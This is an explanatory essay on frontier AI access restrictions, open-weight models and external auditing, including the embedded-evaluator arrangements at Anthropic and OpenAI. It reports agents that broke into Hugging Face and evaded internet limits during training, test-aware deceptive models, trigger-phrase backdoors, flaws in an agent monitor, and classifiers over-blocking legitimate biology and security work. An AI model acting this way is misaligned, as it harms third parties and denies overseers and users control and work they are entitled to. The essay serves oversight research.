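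Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, doubts some of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's public ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed, less than half the number on its dashboard, and listed 247 as withdrawn or duplicates. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for maintainers. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity still considers AI tools incredibly valuable for finding vulnerabilities. His figures suggest that Glasswing's benefits were smaller than the headline numbers suggest, though his figures cover open-source projects and leave out most of what partners fixed in their own products.

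A model on general sale led to more repairs than Mythos Preview in less time. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. This suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs limited defenders more than a lack of access to Mythos Preview did. It doesn't show that Opus is the better tool, because the models were used for different jobs.

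A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

None of these counts measures attacks. A better test would compare break-ins to software that Glasswing had covered with break-ins to similar software it hadn't, after GLM-5.3's weights became public in August. If attackers broke into the covered software less often, the head start probably helped. The comparison would be difficult because Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important and therefore attractive to attackers.

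### Models inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. No customer or criminal had told them to. A stricter list of approved users would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and access policies don't exclude a model's developer.

Developers usually keep running the models they withhold from the public. They test them, use them to write software and may give them considerable freedom in that work. Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview while few others had access. The agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September did so during a training run, before any question of release arose.

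Restricting access somewhat lowers the risk from misalignment. A badly aligned model that millions of people use has many more chances to delete files or exceed its instructions than one that stays on a single company's computers. This is a good reason to withhold a model like GPT-6.1 Astra after it fails an alignment test. But the developer then has to contain the model, and the people who might be harmed if containment fails have no say in how it is done. A company that announces only that a model is too dangerous to release has not told the public about the harm it could cause while the company keeps it.

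### The people a restriction keeps out

Other companies' restrictions also hindered Hugging Face during the break-in, because closed models blocked its questions and it had to turn to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

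Hugging Face needed help within hours and had the staff to run a model itself. A hospital under attack by a gang probably doesn't have that staff, and a capable open model may help the gang more than the hospital. But the hospital won't be much safer if a closed model refuses its security contractor's questions.

Biologists lose research time when access is restricted, as they did with Fable 5's biology classifier. A month's delay to a vaccine project is a harm, but it is harder to notice than a misuse case. An assessment of marginal risk that counts only the attacks a restriction may prevent will make the restriction look better than it is.

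The protection is also unequal. Most of Anthropic's launch partners were very large companies. Anthropic later added organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Cloud Security Alliance, but this still leaves out most of the world's governments, hospitals and small firms. Choosing the makers of widely used software was a sensible way to spread the benefits, because a repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. But such repairs don't fix a program that a small company wrote for its own use. That company had no access to Mythos Preview, and now faces attackers who can use GLM-5.3.

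Restriction also weakens scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues point out that safeguards on hosted models can make some studies impossible, and that once developers retire a hosted model, nobody can repeat experiments on it. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the company's figures fishy and its refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic had a good reason to hold back the details of unpatched flaws, but doing so makes it harder to find out whether the restriction is working.

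### Whether a delay is worth having

Schneier argues that banning a model can at best delay the problem briefly. In June he expected other frontier models to catch up within a few months and open models within a year. The following week, Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, responding to a warning that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. The warning came from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Uren took the agencies to believe that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

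Uren's argument was premature on the evidence available in June, because GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models and withholding those models still kept some capabilities from attackers. GLM-5.3, released two months later, made his argument much stronger. Governments may not be able to hold back the next model like it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review framework covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones.

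A delay can still be valuable if people use it. Schneier accepts this but doubts that they will, because the world has no way to coordinate a response. Software companies, however, can repair their own products without global coordination. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. The programmer behind jyn.dev is alarmed by how cheaply people can now run GLM-5.3-Flash, but is glad that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme fixed flaws before this was possible. Several hundred open-source flaws have been patched, far fewer than were found, but those patches and a more secure Firefox are still worth having.

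How much a delay helps depends on what defenders can finish before it ends. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Z.ai restricted its model to selected security partners for two weeks. Patching one serious bug found by Mythos Preview took that long on average, which left no time to find the bug or install the patch. A five-month delay is enough for a company that can fix and ship its own software, but not for a volunteer with 50 reports to check. Paying for that volunteer's time might lower the risk more than another month of restriction.

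Biology is different because, as Amodei argued, defences could take years to build, much longer than the lags measured for hacking. AISI warns that its hacking results don't apply to other abilities, so the lag for biological weapons could be longer or shorter. If that lag is only a few months, one developer's restriction will do little unless others also keep the ability out of open models, for example by filtering training data.

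The case for a restriction also weakens as open models improve. By Z.ai's own figures, Mythos 5 still scores well above GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so withholding the full model still keeps that extra ability from the public. There is now little reason to refuse the public help with attacks that GLM-5.3 can carry out just as well, except to avoid making them even easier. A developer following Seger and colleagues' advice to restrict models "at least initially" should therefore compare its model's restricted abilities with those of the best open models every few months, and release the ones that attackers already have.

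## Can outsiders check the safety case for a restriction?

Someone has to test a withheld model to find out whether attackers already have its capabilities, but the restriction leaves very few people able to do so. The UK AI Security Institute could confirm some of Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic let it use the model. University researchers without access could not confirm any of the claims, and the launch partners had agreed to use the model only for security work. Tighter restrictions therefore make the public more dependent on the developer's own account of the reasons for them.

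### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the type of access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

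Queries can show that a model has a fault but are a poor way to show that it has none. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, so a million random queries would cover only one in a million of them. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the answer, and use this to search for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour. The search can still fail, but it is much better than guessing. Retraining the model can also bring out abilities that it normally refuses to use.

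None of this requires public weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface on the developer's servers, or in a secure room, without being able to copy the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an evaluator may also need to hide its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise prepare the model for them.

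| Access | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the reasons are consistent and fit the developer's policy | That the tests happened as described and no awkward result is missing |
| Hosted queries | How the public version behaves and how well its safeguards hold | Everything about a withheld model |
| Queries to the withheld model, safeguards off | What the model can do | That it behaves the same way outside tests |
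| Weights, or white-box tools on the developer's servers | What retraining could bring out, and part of what the model computes | How training produced the behaviour |
| Training data, intermediate versions and logs | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether it appeared in internal use | Why managers decided as they did |
| Staff interviews and internal messages | When managers learned of a finding and what else they considered | That staff spoke freely and the messages were complete |

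The suspicion that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the company was short of chips belongs in the last row, because no test of the model could show whether it is true.

Models have also become harder to test from outside. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well only when it recognizes a test, which is one reason Apollo wants white-box access. Developers can mislead testers too. Anthropic might have unintentionally misled them when it secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers.

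Outside checks also depend on when testers receive the model, which has usually been shortly before launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that assessors of its o3 model had early versions as well as the final candidates. That is an improvement, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before launch. The harm may also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

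### Safety scores that measure ability

Most of the public sees only the first row of the table, and much of what a published report contains is benchmark scores. A good score on a "safety" benchmark may simply mean that the model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*

The researchers collected dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of those scores that best captured the differences between models. This sum accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each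 safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If a benchmark ranks five models in the same order as the capability score, except that the top two are swapped, S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Such a benchmark adds little information beyond the capability score.

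Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less with capability. More capable models generally scored as more dangerous on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a narrower meaning than the one critics apply to model documentation. They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

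A developer that cites a higher TruthfulQA score to justify a wider release should show that the score rose by more than would be expected from the model's general improvement. Even a gain no larger than expected may be real, since a model that knows more will probably mislead fewer people, but it doesn't show whether the model will stay within its instructions.

A hacking benchmark should track capability because the ability to hack is the danger, so a high score is fair evidence of danger. But almost every new flagship model will set a record, so a developer that cites only the record can justify restricting whichever model is currently worth the most. A threshold fixed in advance, or a comparison with freely available models, is much harder to manipulate in this way.

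### Protection for uninvited testers

Anyone with an account can attack a hosted model's safeguards, but the developer's terms usually forbid it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models or published what they found.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting faults. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second is harder to keep, because criminals will also claim to be researchers. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, or that developers could at least give suspended researchers a reason and an appeal.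 They considered companies' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

Adoption has been uneven. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", but it was unclear what that phrase covered. Anthropic has paid people to attack its classifiers, which is useful, but the company chooses what they attack. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, published a standard promise for AI testing that its customers can choose to adopt.

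In October 2024 the US Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. That reasoning is sound, so a company's promise not to suspend researchers' accounts matters at least as much as its promise not to sue them.

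*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added a proposal for a centre that would pass reports of a flaw to every affected developer, since a jailbreak for one model often works on others. Measures like these would help outsiders check claims that a hosted model's safeguards are good enough, or that they need to block so much. They would not help anyone test a withheld model that they have no access to.

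### The promise of employee-like access

In autumn 2026, developers responded to that problem by promising to bring testers inside. Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay and committed Anthropic to admitting them. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

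OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort and on devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

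OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, of which the public saw only a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot shows that outsiders with deep access can find faults that a company has missed, but readers of the summary still have to trust the people who wrote it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in generous terms for evaluators.

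### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators, it argued, could see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

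Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

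METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. A middle tier of evaluators sees less but can also publish without permission. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is in that tier, although biology is the field where Anthropic's classifiers have blocked legitimate users the most. If SecureBio concluded that a biology safeguard was much broader than the danger required, Anthropic could refuse to let it publish the finding, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.

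The size of the team also limits what METR can do. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get rotating teams and procedures that have been examined for decades, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

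### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. In its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The table draws mainly on Mowshowitz's detailed account of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
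| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and intermediate versions, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
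| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Interpretability work to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems, with limits not spelled out | Lessons from the work, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

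Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. METR can choose what to look for within the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the monitoring system, still awaited agreement on its scope. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's task looks more like contract work than an audit. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

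Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that managers saw a bad test result and launched anyway, Apollo would need a document to prove it or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it makes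 the last row of the access table very hard to fill in.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news is unlikely to volunteer it.

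Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers and chooses whom they may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) This objection is serious for an audit of the company's decisions, but less so for Transluce's review of alignment tests, where most of the evidence is in the tests themselves.

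Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. Another, Tomek Korbak, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their criticism, because people who can see only agreed material and speak only to approved colleagues do not have employee-like access.

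OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. OpenAI also has a legitimate worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, a fear AI companies share according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and METR is working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic accepted that risk on much looser terms, so the worry doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI's terms had to be so tight.

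For anyone trying to check a restriction, the choice of what the four assessments cover is a bigger problem than the limits on access. Mowshowitz points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All four could go perfectly without revealing why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2. The only planned work that bears directly on the question is a further assessment of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

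### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had committed to. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

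Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, gives Chen's defence in more detail. The part of training in question was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the evaluators had access to its transcripts, monitors and staff. Chen said Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much access OpenAI would allow.

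Even on Chen's account, one run is too little evidence for the conclusions Apollo set out to reach. Apollo's brief includes the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Even a perfect record of one training run can't support that claim, because OpenAI's staff use models in many other ways. It could support a narrower claim about what that run rewarded. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

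That would still be informative, because Apollo can say which evidence it lacked. Under the summer pilot's terms, the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so such a dispute might have stayed private. No source gives a date for Apollo's final report.

### Whether open weights would be better

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, was an early advocate of releasing model weights to help safety research. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, co-founded the group in 2020 to build models like GPT-3 and release them openly. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), he argued that safety researchers without corporate budgets needed large models to work on, and that well-funded organisations would copy GPT-3 whatever EleutherAI did. The group published the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in June 2021 and a 20-billion-parameter model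 in February 2022.

EleutherAI's most useful contribution to research was Pythia, a set of 16 models released in 2023. EleutherAI also published the training data, the order in which it was used, and 154 intermediate versions of each model. A researcher can take a sentence from the data, find when a model was first trained on it, and test whether the model had memorised it afterwards. Anyone can run this test or repeat it to check someone else's result. For most open-weight models, the developers keep the training data and intermediate versions private.

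The counter-argument is that approved access can supply the same knowledge at less risk. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can review a developer's sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without disclosing secrets. A specialist evaluator can also use its expertise at several developers. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, this kind of review is clearly better than publishing the weights for the public to test.

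A conclusion is less trustworthy if nobody can repeat the work behind it. Researchers showed that tamper-resistant training was weaker than its developers had reported, and they needed only the weights to test the claim. If access had required approval, they would also have needed permission from the developers whose claim they doubted.

Open models can't replace approved access either, because researchers can't learn what Mythos 5 can do by studying Pythia. Open models are most useful for developing and challenging methods, which evaluators can then apply to a restricted model. This works only if the evaluators with approved access can publish results the developer dislikes. METR has that right at Anthropic, while SecureBio needs the company's permission to publish.
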